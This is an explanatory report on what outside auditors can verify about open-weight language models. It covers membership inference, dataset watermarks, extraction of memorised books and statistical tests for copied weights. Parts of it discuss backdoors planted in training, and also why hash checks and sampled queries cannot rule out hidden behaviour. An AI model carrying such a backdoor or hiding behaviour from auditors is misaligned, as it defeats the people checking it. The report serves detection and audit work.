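# Auditing open-weight AI models: what can be verified about their training data, hidden behaviour and developers' aims, and whether self-hosting gives sovereignty

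## What an auditor of an open-weight model has and lacks

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that a model learns in training. Together with the model's architecture, the fixed layout of calculations that use these numbers, they determine what it outputs for a given input. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run or change the model without asking its developer. Most developers who release weights keep back the training data and the records of how training went. An auditor, meaning here an outsider who tests a model and reports on it, therefore has the model but very little information about how it was made. How much an auditor can establish from the model alone matters to the firms and governments that now build on these models, some of them for the sake of sovereignty, or control over the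 AI they depend on.

### Who makes these models and who uses them

Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, names Zhipu's GLM 5.3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. The main large American models of 2026 include Nvidia's Nemotron 3 series and Inkling, from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). That article, from the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, summarises a report by Hugging Face, the platform on which developers publish weights. Europe's best-known developer is Mistral, in France. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones.

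Hugging Face hosts more than three million public models. *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026) puts the Chinese share of its downloads at 41%. Downloads are a poor measure of use because automated systems fetch the same file repeatedly and small models dominate the count. 华尔街见闻 reports that, where the size is known, models with under a billion weights account for 83% of all downloads to date and models with over 100 billion for 1%. Traffic is a better guide to the large models. Mozilla's count covers only traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. Of the ten models that handled the most text there in August 2026, eight were open-weight, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight.

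Developers also build new models from existing ones, so a fault in one popular base model can turn up in thousands of others. Hugging Face counts more than 170,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of the platform's autumn report. In South Korea, a think tank examined 1,845 models that local accounts published between January and August 2026. It found that 49.3% had a Chinese base model and 35.9% an American one, according to Ma (2026), *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

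### How training turns data into weights

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each token that might come next. Training usually begins with random weights. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a program feeds the model a batch of text, compares the model's probabilities with the tokens that really came next, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the right tokens likelier. Write θ for the full set of weights, x for the batch of text at step t, L for the size of the prediction error and η for a small step size. One step is then

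θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t), x(t))

where ∇L, the gradient, lists how fast the error would grow with each weight. (Working systems use refinements of this rule.) Pretraining repeats the step over trillions of tokens, and models get most of their core knowledge from it, as Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note in their survey of the field.

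Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring program grades them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the model needs no text to imitate. The scorer is often a second model that has learned to predict human ratings. The scoring rule encodes what the developer wanted, but releases seldom include it.

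None of this leaves a readable record. The final weights are the starting weights plus the sum of all the small shifts:

θ(final) = θ(0) − η Σ ∇L(θ(t), x(t))

The auditor has the final weights, which are the starting weights plus every update made during training. This total doesn't show what the individual updates were, and each update also depended on the weights at that moment, and so on all the text before it. Two different collections of text could produce models that behave almost alike. The weights also take up far less space than the training text. A model with 27 billion weights, like one popular version of Qwen, takes up 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Ten trillion tokens of text, at roughly four bytes each, take up 40 terabytes, about 740 times as much. Models memorise some passages, but the weights cannot contain most of the text word for word, so an auditor has to infer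 what the training data included.

### What a release contains

A typical release contains the weights, the tokenizer (the rules for splitting text into tokens), a configuration file that specifies the architecture, a licence, and a model card, in which the developer describes the model and reports test results. It leaves out the training data, the rules for filtering that data, the training code, the training logs, and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training.

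The model card supplies little of this missing information. When Casper and colleagues surveyed attempts to keep dangerous material out of training data, they could not compare the results precisely, partly because model cards often omit how much data the developer filtered out.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, objects to the common practice of calling such releases "open source". Its *Open Source AI Definition*, published in 2024, requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data that a skilled person could "build a substantially equivalent system". A fully open model releases more than this definition requires.

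| Item | Typical open-weight release | Open Source AI Definition | Fully open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training code | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training data | No | Full description, plus whatever data the developer can legally share | Yes |
| Intermediate checkpoints | No | Optional | Yes |

Few prominent models meet even the middle standard. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* reports that when volunteers tested the definition on existing models, OLMo, Pythia, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2, Mistral's Mixtral and X's Grok failed because of missing components, unsuitable licences or both. In August 2026 Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe. Half of the ten most-used models in its report carry a licence that the initiative has approved for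 software, but a licence only sets out what people may do with the files they get. Some models are fully open, including a national model that a public consortium in Switzerland trained and released with its data and code.

Some critics think the 2024 definition requires too little. According to Schneier on Security's *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, the training data is a neural network's source code, so a definition that lets developers withhold it "makes no sense". The Open Source Initiative replies that the law often forbids sharing medical records or copyrighted text, that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche, and that people who modify a model do not necessarily need the original data. The last point is fair, since developers routinely fine-tune Qwen and Llama without having seen their training data. But the critics have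 the stronger case on auditing, because a description of a dataset is only another claim by the developer, and an auditor cannot search it for a planted document. Even with the dataset itself, an auditor would need training records that outsiders can check to establish that the developer trained on that data and nothing else.

### Three kinds of access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort audits by what the auditor gets to see. With black-box access the auditor can send the model inputs and read the outputs. White-box access opens up the internals: the weights, the gradients, and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers that the model computes on the way to an answer. It also lets the auditor fine-tune the model. What they call outside-the-box access covers the developer's documents, code, training data and internal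 test results, and can extend to help from its staff. (Grey-box access, to a few internals such as output probabilities, lies between the first two.)

An auditor who downloads the weights has both black-box and white-box access to the model, limited only by computing power. When Casper and colleagues wrote, professional auditors of the leading closed models usually had less access; as far as was publicly known, companies had mostly let them only send queries. An auditor with white-box access can use gradients to calculate which changes to an input push the model towards a failure, instead of guessing and trying again. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, which can bring back abilities that safety training had suppressed. Having the weights also lets the auditor test the model by itself, whereas a closed service may add filters whose effects an outsider cannot separate from the model's.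 But a company that offers the same open-weight model as a chat service may add its own filters and instructions, which an audit of the weights does not cover.

The auditor of an open-weight model lacks outside-the-box access, which includes access to the training data. Studies that Casper and colleagues cite found hateful material and child-abuse content that earlier users of popular training datasets had overlooked. Anyone could have examined those datasets, because they were public. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares levels of access by how close each brings the auditor to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. Open weights fit this scale badly because they let the auditor copy the model perfectly without being able to rebuild it.

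### Four claims an audit might make

An audit report could make any of these claims about a model, and they need very different evidence:

- This is the file that the developer published.
- The model does X.
- The model never does X.
- The developer meant the model to do X.

An auditor can use cryptography to check that a downloaded model file is the one the developer released. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 256 bits. Changing one weight gives a completely different string, and the function is designed to make it infeasible to find another file with the same string. If the developer publishes the hash, the auditor can compute the hash of the downloaded copy and compare the two. The developer can also sign the hash with a private key, which lets anyone with the matching public key confirm who published the file. Both checks depend on getting the hash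 or the public key from a source an attacker does not control, because someone who can replace the weights on a download page can probably also replace the hash printed next to them. The checks should also cover the tokenizer and the configuration file, because changing either can alter the model's output even if the weights are the same.

A matching hash is no evidence for the other three claims. If an employee plants a backdoor (a behaviour that appears only when the input meets some condition) during training, it is in the weights before anyone computes the hash. Every faithful copy will pass the check, and the signature will confirm that the backdoored file is authentic. The original hash also helps little with derived models, because fine-tuning and quantization (storing each weight less precisely to save memory) both change the weights. The derived file's hash will differ from the original's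 whether the cause was harmless rounding or sabotage.

An auditor can show that a model does X with one recorded run. Anyone with the same model file can repeat the run using the same prompt and settings, which is an advantage over a closed model that its developer may change at any time. To estimate how often the model does X, the auditor has to test a sample of prompts, and the estimate holds for prompts like those in the sample.

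It is much harder to show that a model never does something. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible inputs of just twenty tokens, far too many to test. Casper and colleagues point out that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. They suggest that a model's internals can provide a different kind of evidence. Suppose an auditor worries that a model tells conservative and liberal users what each wants to hear. If it were impossible to work out the user's politics from the model's activations, that would be stronger evidence against the worry than any number of sample conversations. But an auditor who tries to do this and fails may have used too weak a method, and thorough analysis of large models remains an unsolved problem.

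Intent is harder still to establish, because the same behaviour can have several causes. If a model's answers are too favourable to its developer's products, the developer may have rewarded such answers on purpose. The training data may also have contained many of the company's press releases, which nobody thought to remove, or the developer may have trained the model on the outputs of another model whose answers already had this bias. All three could produce nearly the same weights. An auditor could tell them apart with the scoring rules, the filtering code or the internal emails, but a typical open-weight release includes none of these, whether it comes from Alibaba, Mistral or Nvidia.

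## Finding out what data a model was trained on

An auditor without access to a model's training data can still test whether it included a particular text. Training on a text lowers the model's prediction error on that text, and some of this effect lasts until the end of training. The auditor can look for this effect in one text or across a whole collection, or try to get the model to reproduce a passage word for word. The tokenizer and the weights also provide some rougher evidence about the training data.

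### Testing for a single text

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given text was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) tried it on classification models built with commercial services such as Google's and Amazon's. One of the datasets held hospital discharge records, where showing that a person's record was in the data reveals that they were a patient. Researchers therefore call these tests attacks. They call texts in the training data members and all other texts non-members.

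The simplest test uses the loss, which measures how improbable the model rated the text x:

ℓ(x) = −(1/n) Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Here n is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model assigned to each actual token, given the ones before it. Because training lowers the loss on members, the auditor can pick a threshold and flag every text whose loss falls below it. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) starts from this rule. The rule is weak because the loss depends mostly on how predictable the text is. Any capable model has a low loss on a standard software licence, but it can have a high loss on a page of serial numbers that was in its training data.

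*Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) lists two common refinements. Min-K% averages over only the least likely tokens in the text. Reference calibration compares the loss with that of a second model, ideally one whose developer did not train it on the text:

score(x) = ℓ(x; reference) − ℓ(x; target)

If the target and reference models predict the text equally well, the score is near zero. For a fine-tuned model, the obvious reference is its base model. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) uses the base model because the difference between the two isolates what fine-tuning changed. An auditor testing for pretraining data needs a reference model from another source.

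The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, uses many reference models. The tester trains each one on a random half of a large pool of texts, so about half of the models train on x and half don't. The tester then records the loss on x in every reference model and fits one curve to the losses of the models that trained on x and another to the rest. Finally, the tester measures the target model's loss on x and asks which curve fits it better:

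Λ(x) = p(ℓ | x in the training data) / p(ℓ | x not in the training data)

If Λ is 20, the observed loss is twenty times as probable for a model that trained on x as for one that did not. The tester flags x if Λ exceeds a chosen threshold.

### Why the false positive rate matters most

The true positive rate is the share of members that a test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags. A stricter threshold lowers both. Many papers sum up performance across all thresholds with the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

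An auditor who is about to accuse a developer also needs to know how many of the flags are correct. Suppose the auditor checks 10,000 documents, 100 of which were in the training data, using a test with a true positive rate of 5% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The test flags about 5 of the 100 training documents and about 10 of the other 9,900, so about two in three flags are wrong. If the false positive rate were 1%, the test would wrongly flag about 99 documents and still correctly flag only about 5. Training documents are usually rare among the documents that someone might want to check, so a test is of little use unless it can still find them at a very low false positive rate.

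### How well the strongest tests work

LiRA takes a lot of compute to run on language models, because the tester has to train every reference model from scratch. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 small models, with 10 million to 1 billion weights each and the architecture of OpenAI's GPT-2, on a public collection of web text called C4. Each attack used 128 reference models. When the training followed a standard recipe, with one pass over the data and about twenty tokens per weight, the AUC stayed below 0.7, at 0.699 for a model with 85 million weights and 0.553 for the largest. Repetition made the attack more successful, with the AUC rising from 0.620 for a 44-million-weight model trained in one pass to 0.744 for the same architecture trained in two passes over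 half as much text.

Hayes and colleagues also looked at the 1,000 texts that LiRA flagged most confidently as members in one model, and 287 of them were not. The error rate was this high even though about half of all the texts in the pool were members, a far higher share than an auditor would normally meet. These tests also ran in nearly ideal conditions, since the researchers could train the reference models on the same kind of data as the target, which an auditor of Qwen or Llama does not have.

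Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran a randomised experiment using a real developer's training recipe. They used OLMo 2 1B, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, whose exact order of training data anyone can reconstruct. They collected 7,814 pairs of documents, matched for source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to insert. Then they re-ran the model's 50-billion-token mid-training stage, which follows the main part of pretraining, with the chosen documents swapped in. As a reference they used the institute's own model, which had been through the same stage without those documents and is a better reference than a real auditor would have.

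The main results cover 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document was new to the model and was inserted once. In 85.4% of these pairs, the inserted document gained more probability than its partner, so training on a document once leaves a trace. But the trace varies too much between documents to settle individual cases. The AUC was 0.767, and the test identified 3.8% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, and 0.19% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. In the example with 10,000 documents, the lower rate would produce an expected 0.2 true flags alongside the ten false ones. A refined score that allows for the noise in each document raised the two detection rates to 8.8% and 2.94%. Without a reference model, no score identified more than 1.6% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, where guessing would identify 1%.

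Some texts are much easier to detect than others. With a separate threshold for each source, and again at a false positive rate of 1%, the test caught 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, which are short and often formulaic, and 5.5% of scientific papers. Papers were easier to detect when the training data contained more copies of them. The test caught 6% of papers included once, 14% of those included twice, 41% of those included four times and 79% of those included eight times, though the figures for repeated papers are rough because each is based on only about a hundred pairs. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning left 89% of the average effect in place, so a developer cannot rely on them to prevent detection.

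The choice of reference model also makes a large difference. A model trained on the same data in a different order worked almost as well as the ideal reference, with an AUC of 0.745. The published checkpoint from before the mid-training stage gave an AUC of only 0.603. An auditor of a typical open-weight model can't train the better reference without the training data, and can use the weaker one only if the developer has released an earlier checkpoint.

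### Why a membership test is not proof

The researchers in both experiments could measure their false positive rates because they had decided at random which texts went into the training data. An auditor of somebody else's model cannot do that. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that ordinary membership inference therefore cannot prove that a text was in the training data.

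They argue that a novelist who wants to prove a developer used her book must show a low false positive rate, meaning that the same model, trained on everything except the book, would be unlikely to score as highly on it. Measuring that rate would require training such models and testing them. Outsiders do not know what the rest of the data was, and they could rarely afford the training if they did.

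Researchers have therefore estimated the false positive rate on other texts that cannot have been in the training data, such as articles published after the model's cutoff date. But newer articles mention newer events and may differ in topic and style, so a test that seems to detect membership may actually be detecting a text's date. Banaei and colleagues cite Das and others, who showed that on several benchmarks, simple classifiers with no access to the model beat published membership inference attacks.

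More careful matching doesn't fully solve the problem, because publishing a text changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne". A developer then removes every excerpt of the Harry Potter books from its training data. Its model will still give the real text a lower loss than a version with the other name, because it has trained on encyclopedia entries, reviews and fan sites about Harry Potter. The test would therefore wrongly indicate that the developer had trained on the books.

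In the OLMo experiment, this kind of error was larger than the effect of training on a particular paper. Scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues never inserted still gained 0.042 in log-probability per token, because the model had trained on other papers from the same site. Training on a paper itself added only another 0.023. An auditor who compared the two models without a matched set of unused papers would mostly measure whether the training data contained similar papers. The objection therefore seems right for an arbitrary text. An auditor can use a high score to decide where to look, but the developer can always reply that nobody knows how often the test is wrong.

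### Random markers and watermarks

Data owners can get around the objection if they prepare before they publish. Suppose a newspaper adds a random nine-digit number to an article, somewhere that a web crawler will collect it but readers won't notice it. Later, an auditor computes a suspect model's loss on the real number and on the other numbers that the newspaper could have drawn, and ranks them all. If the model never trained on the marker, the real number is just one random draw among many. Zhang and colleagues show that the chance of its landing among the k lowest losses is then at most

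false positive rate ≤ k / |X|

where |X| is the number of possible markers. If the real number ranks in the lowest 1%, the false positive rate is at most 1%. The bound holds whatever else is in the training data, and nobody has to train another model. Open weights make the test easy to run, since the auditor can compute as many losses as needed and anyone can repeat the calculation.

The bound limits only false accusations, and the test may still miss a marker that the developer trained on. If a single exposure to a whole document leaves as faint a trace as Banaei and colleagues found, one short marker will often go undetected, so an owner would want to repeat it across many pages. A developer's cleaning software might also delete strings that look random. The method doesn't work for texts that the owner published without a marker.

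Watermarks spread the marker through the text itself. The owner uses a secret random key to favour certain words over others, and a model that trains on enough of this text picks up the same slight preference. *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection* (2026) reports that the standard formulas for the chance of a false alarm can fail, even after careful removal of duplicates, because the model, the sample of texts and the key interact. It instead runs the detector with many other random keys and ranks the real key's result among theirs. If the real key comes first out of 1,000, the p-value (the chance of a result at least this strong if the developer did not use the data) is 0.001. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) applies the same logic to pairs of words that the key selects, and needs only the model's outputs. Its guarantee assumes that the outputs of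 a model that never trained on the data are independent of the secret key, which is a much weaker assumption than ordinary membership tests require.

### Testing a whole collection

Dataset inference tests whether a model was trained on a collection of texts by combining evidence from many of them, which averages out random noise. In the OLMo experiment, the inserted document gained on average 0.0221 more than its partner in log-probability per token, with a standard deviation of 0.0309 across pairs. The noise in a single pair is larger than the effect, but averaging 13 pairs reduces it to 0.0309/√13, or about 0.0086, and the effect is then about two and a half times as large as the noise. Banaei and colleagues calculate that 13 pairs are enough to detect training on the collection 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. With only the earlier published checkpoint as a reference,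 87 pairs are needed.

However, averaging does not remove bias. Banaei and colleagues tested 13 scientific papers that they had never inserted into the training data, using unused StackExchange posts for comparison. The test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. Testing more papers would only have made the wrong result look more certain. The method needs a comparison set of unused texts of the same kind, which owners rarely have. For instance, an author's unpublished drafts tend to be rougher than the final versions.

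*Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) suggests generating the comparison set with a language model that imitates the author. The paper acknowledges that the generated text may differ from the author's, which would bring the bias back. It also points out that an accuser could supply a mismatched set to frame a developer, so the auditor should check where the set came from.

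Large publishers may be in the best position to use these tests. They could keep a random sample of future articles off the web, or mark a random half of them. Either step would give an auditor the random selection that made the OLMo experiment work, but the publisher would have to leave some articles unpublished or alter them.

### Getting the model to reproduce a text

A model sometimes memorises a passage so thoroughly that an auditor can make it produce the passage. The usual test splits a text into an opening and a continuation, gives the model the opening, and checks whether it produces the continuation exactly. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, replaced this yes-or-no result with a probability. For a continuation of 50 tokens after an opening of a tokens, the probability is

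p(z) = ∏ p(z_t | z_1, …, z_{t−1}), for t = a+1 to a+50

One pass through the model gives the probability of each token in the continuation, so the auditor can multiply these together without generating any text. The result is normally tiny. Even if the model gave each token a probability of 90%, a 50-token continuation would have a probability of only 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to 200 books and 14 models. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that Meta is known to have used for its Llama models. The researchers moved through each book ten characters at a time, gave the model 50 tokens and computed the probability of the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%. Most models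 had memorised little or nothing of most books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of passages in Books3 on average, but the share varied hugely between books. It had memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*, and extracted passages covered about 96% of the first Harry Potter book. Given only the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and some help restarting at the chapter breaks, the model generated a nearly exact copy of that whole book.

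They also used the method on models whose developers have not said whether they trained on Books3. From the passages they extracted, they concluded that DeepSeek's V1, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Google's Gemma 2 were very likely trained on at least parts of some of the books. Passages extracted from Llama 3.1 70B covered 49.1% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, compared with 5.8% for the similarly sized Qwen 2.5 and 3.9% for the DeepSeek model. A lower figure does not show that a developer used less pirated material, since choices such as removing duplicates also affect how much a model memorises.

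Extraction is less vulnerable to Zhang and colleagues' objection than a membership score is. They accept extraction of a long, distinctive passage as proof that the model was trained on it, because the passage could plausibly have continued in so many other ways that a model would almost never produce the right words by luck. Cooper and colleagues checked this with novels published in 2025, after the Llama models were trained. In one of them, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no passage came within twelve orders of magnitude of their threshold. Slight differences between old and new novels can't explain a gap that wide.

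The evidence weakens quickly as passages get shorter. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, gives 50 tokens, or about 37 words, as the field's accepted minimum. Cooper criticises *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. That figure counted matches of as few as five words, pooled across a hundred attempts for each excerpt, and the prompts contained detailed summaries of the excerpts. The paper did not run the same procedure on books outside the training data, so nobody can tell how much of the figure reflects memorisation. Cooper published the criticism partly because people preparing copyright lawsuits wanted to cite *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*.

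Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, turn the comparison with unused texts into a formal test. The auditor scores the suspect passage and N similar passages that were certainly not in the training data, and computes

p-value = (1 + number of unused passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

For Wikipedia passages, the largest OLMo 2 model reproduced ten-token continuations from outside its training data about 24% as often as those from inside it, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation at that length was just predictable English. For 50-token continuations from books, the calibrated probability thresholds for Llama 3.1 70B were as low as 10^−27. A passage can therefore show signs of memorisation even when it is too improbable for anyone to extract by sampling. Using such evidence requires exact probabilities, which favours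 auditors of open-weight models. But at these thresholds the result again depends on how well the comparison texts match the texts being tested.

Even a clear extraction does not reveal where the developer got the text. According to the 2025 book study, Microsoft's Phi-4 was not trained on whole copyrighted books, yet the researchers extracted passages from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The passages were widely copied quotations from sources such as the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. To show that a model was trained on a book itself, an auditor should look for long passages that nobody quotes. Even then, the text could have come from a pirate site or another model's outputs.

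### Clues in the tokenizer and the weights

An auditor who has no particular text in mind can still learn something about the overall mix of data from the tokenizer. Most tokenizers are built with byte-pair encoding, in which a program starts with single bytes and merges the most common pair of neighbouring symbols in a sample of text into a new token, repeating this thousands of times. The tokenizer file lists the merges in order, and that order depends on how common each pair was. If pairs typical of Python code come early, the sample contained a lot of code.

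*Data Mixture Inference* (2024) uses this list to estimate the shares of different languages and kinds of text. In tests on tokenizers with known mixtures, the method recovered the shares precisely. It put the non-English share at 39% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 47% for Mistral's Nemo, and found that about 60% of the data behind the tokenizers of GPT-3.5 and Claude was code. These figures describe the sample the developer used to build the tokenizer, and the model may have trained on a different mix. Developers also reuse each other's tokenizers. Meta built Llama 3's by extending GPT-3.5's, so part of its list reflects OpenAI's choice of data.

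The weights can offer hints about fine-tuning data if the auditor also has the base model. The difference between the two sets of weights is the sum of the fine-tuning updates, so the auditor can search for texts that would have pushed the weights in a similar direction. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses gradients to select such texts from a large public collection, then trains a new model on them to see how closely it matches the original. In a test of sorting news stories by topic, a model trained on randomly selected texts reached 65% accuracy, one trained on the gradient-selected texts reached 80%, and the best comparison model reached 88%.

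The method works even when none of the real training texts are in the public collection. That makes it useful for finding out what kind of data shaped a model, but the texts it finds are substitutes, so an auditor can't present them as the developer's data. The experiments also started from a known base model, so they don't show that the method could recover a pretraining set of trillions of tokens.

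### Why exclusion is harder to show than inclusion

A long, distinctive passage that a model reproduces is good evidence that the passage was in its training data, but an auditor learns very little when a model fails to reproduce one. Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta, wrote the novel *Sandman Slim*, which is in Books3, a dataset Meta used. But Cooper and colleagues could extract less than 0.4% of the book from any model, even counting passages with just a 1% chance of being reproduced. An auditor with only the weights might have wrongly concluded that Meta hadn't used it.

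A negative membership test is not much better. If an auditor starts out thinking that a document is equally likely to have been in the data or not, a positive result from the OLMo test that caught 3.8% of members at a false positive rate of 1% raises the probability that it was a member from 50% to 79%. A negative result lowers it only to 49.3%. For a document that the developer would have used eight times, if at all, a negative result would lower the probability to about 18%. A sensitive test can therefore show that heavy repetition is unlikely, but a promise to exclude a document also rules out using it once.

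Testing a whole collection at once could in principle do better. One such test detected use 80% of the time, but in an experiment with a nearly perfect reference model and documents inserted word for word. For a model with secret training data, the auditor does not know how often the test would miss. The developer may have used only part of the collection, and *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) reports that its method can fail when developers train on fewer than half of the samples. The developer may also have paraphrased the texts, or used them so early that their effect faded during later training. In the OLMo experiment, documents from the first sixth of the stage kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end.

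Developers often say they excluded certain data from training, such as private medical records, pirated books or the answers to benchmark tests. An auditor may be able to disprove such a claim by extracting one long passage of that data from the model. But the weights cannot prove the claim true, because a model that was trained on the data but retained no detectable trace of it would pass the same tests.

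## Tracing a model's descent from other models

A developer can build on someone else's model by copying its weights and training them further, as thousands of developers do with Qwen, or by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. An auditor can find strong statistical evidence of copied weights by comparing the two model files. Distillation rarely leaves proof in the weights, so accusations of it rely mainly on records held by the company whose model supplied the outputs.

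### What developers disclose

An auditor would normally start with the model's page on Hugging Face, where developers can name the base model and repeat its licence terms, though many don't. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (2026), Xu, Ye and colleagues measured how fast this information disappears. They collected the pages of 2.14 million models in October 2025 and extracted about a million links between models and their parents. They picked 1,916 original models whose licences forbid certain harmful uses and followed 133,812 of their descendants.

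The share of descendants that still showed such a restriction halved every 1.31 steps. At that rate, about 59% would show it after one step and 20% after three. At seven steps, only 9% of models had enough public licence information, on their own pages and their ancestors', for an outsider to work out their status. The licences of Python software packages, which list their dependencies in machine-readable form, also became less restrictive over the first two steps but then levelled off.

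A licence restriction that no longer appears on a model's page may still be legally binding. Xu and colleagues simulated a rule under which models automatically inherit their ancestors' licence terms. Applying it to half of the pages with missing terms didn't help at seven steps of descent, because many families have no ancestor with stated terms to inherit. Making developers declare a licence worked better. But the study could only find derivations that the pages mention in some way. If a developer hides which base model it used, an auditor has to compare weights.

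### Testing for copied weights

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues provide a statistical test for this in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025). Its null hypothesis is that the weights of the two models are independent:

H₀: θ₁ ⊥ θ₂

This holds if the two developers began training from separate random weights. The test treats only the starting weights as random, so two models count as independent even if they were trained on identical data or one was distilled from the other.

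The test relies on the arbitrary order of a network's hidden units. Each layer of a language model contains a block of thousands of these units, each of which computes one number from the layer's input. Swapping unit 5 with unit 900, along with all their connections, doesn't change the model's output. The starting weights are random and the usual training rules are the same for every unit, so training was equally likely to produce any order. Fine-tuning adjusts each unit without moving it, so a fine-tuned copy keeps the order of its base model.

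The auditor first measures how similar the two models' weights are. The auditor then shuffles the hidden units of one model at random, measures the similarity again, and repeats this T times:

p-value = (1 + number of shuffled versions at least as similar) / (T + 1)

If the models are unrelated, the original order is just another random order, so it has a 1% chance of ranking first out of 100. If one is a fine-tuned copy of the other, shuffling destroys the match and the original order ranks first. The random markers that data owners can plant in their texts work on the same principle. The guarantee against false alarms requires assumptions about the training of only one of the two models, so a developer can test a rival's model without trusting the rival's account of how it was trained.

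With 99 shuffles, the p-value cannot fall below 0.01. To get smaller p-values with little computation, Zhu and colleagues pair each hidden unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. In related models, a unit tends to pair with the one in the same position, while in unrelated models the pairing is random. The rank correlation between the pairing and the original order has a known distribution under the null hypothesis, which gives a p-value directly. They then combine the p-values from all the layers.

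Researchers ran the tests on 21 models with the same architecture as Meta's Llama 7B, or 210 pairs. The tests identified all 69 related pairs. The p-values for Llama 2 paired with several of its descendants were below about 10^−308, the smallest number the software could store. The tests also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, was derived from Llama 2 70B. Comparing the models' outputs was much less reliable. Llama 2's next-token probabilities were closer to those of Amber, an unrelated model, than to those of its descendant Code Llama.

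### What survives further training and disguise

Evidence of copying can survive extensive fine-tuning. Llemma, a mathematics model, builds on Llama 2 with 750 billion tokens of further training, 37.5% of the number used to train Llama 2 itself, and the tests still linked the two models.

Someone who copies a model can defeat the basic test by shuffling the model's hidden units, which makes their order look random without hurting performance. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test that uses the two sets of incoming weights each hidden unit has in these models, the gate and up projections. The auditor runs text through both models, pairs their units using the gate values, pairs them again using the up values, and checks whether the two pairings agree. A copier who reorders the units has to move both sets of weights together, so the pairings still agree in related models.

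This second test has no mathematical guarantee. But on 141 unrelated pairs its results were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as real p-values would be, and on every related pair they were close to zero. It still worked after the researchers replaced one of a model's blocks with a new one, trained from scratch to imitate it. It also works on pruned models, which developers make by removing parts of a larger model. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, and the test identified which layers Meta had probably kept. Within the first layer's block, it matched the smaller model's 8,192 hidden units to likely originals among the larger model's 14,336.

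Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, compare the embeddings instead. These are the lists of numbers, one list per token, that a model uses to represent its vocabulary. The method finds the rotation that best lines up the two models' embeddings, then checks how close this rotation is to a simple reordering of the columns. If n is the length of each list and c measures the closeness, the p-value is roughly at most

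n! · e^(−c²/2)

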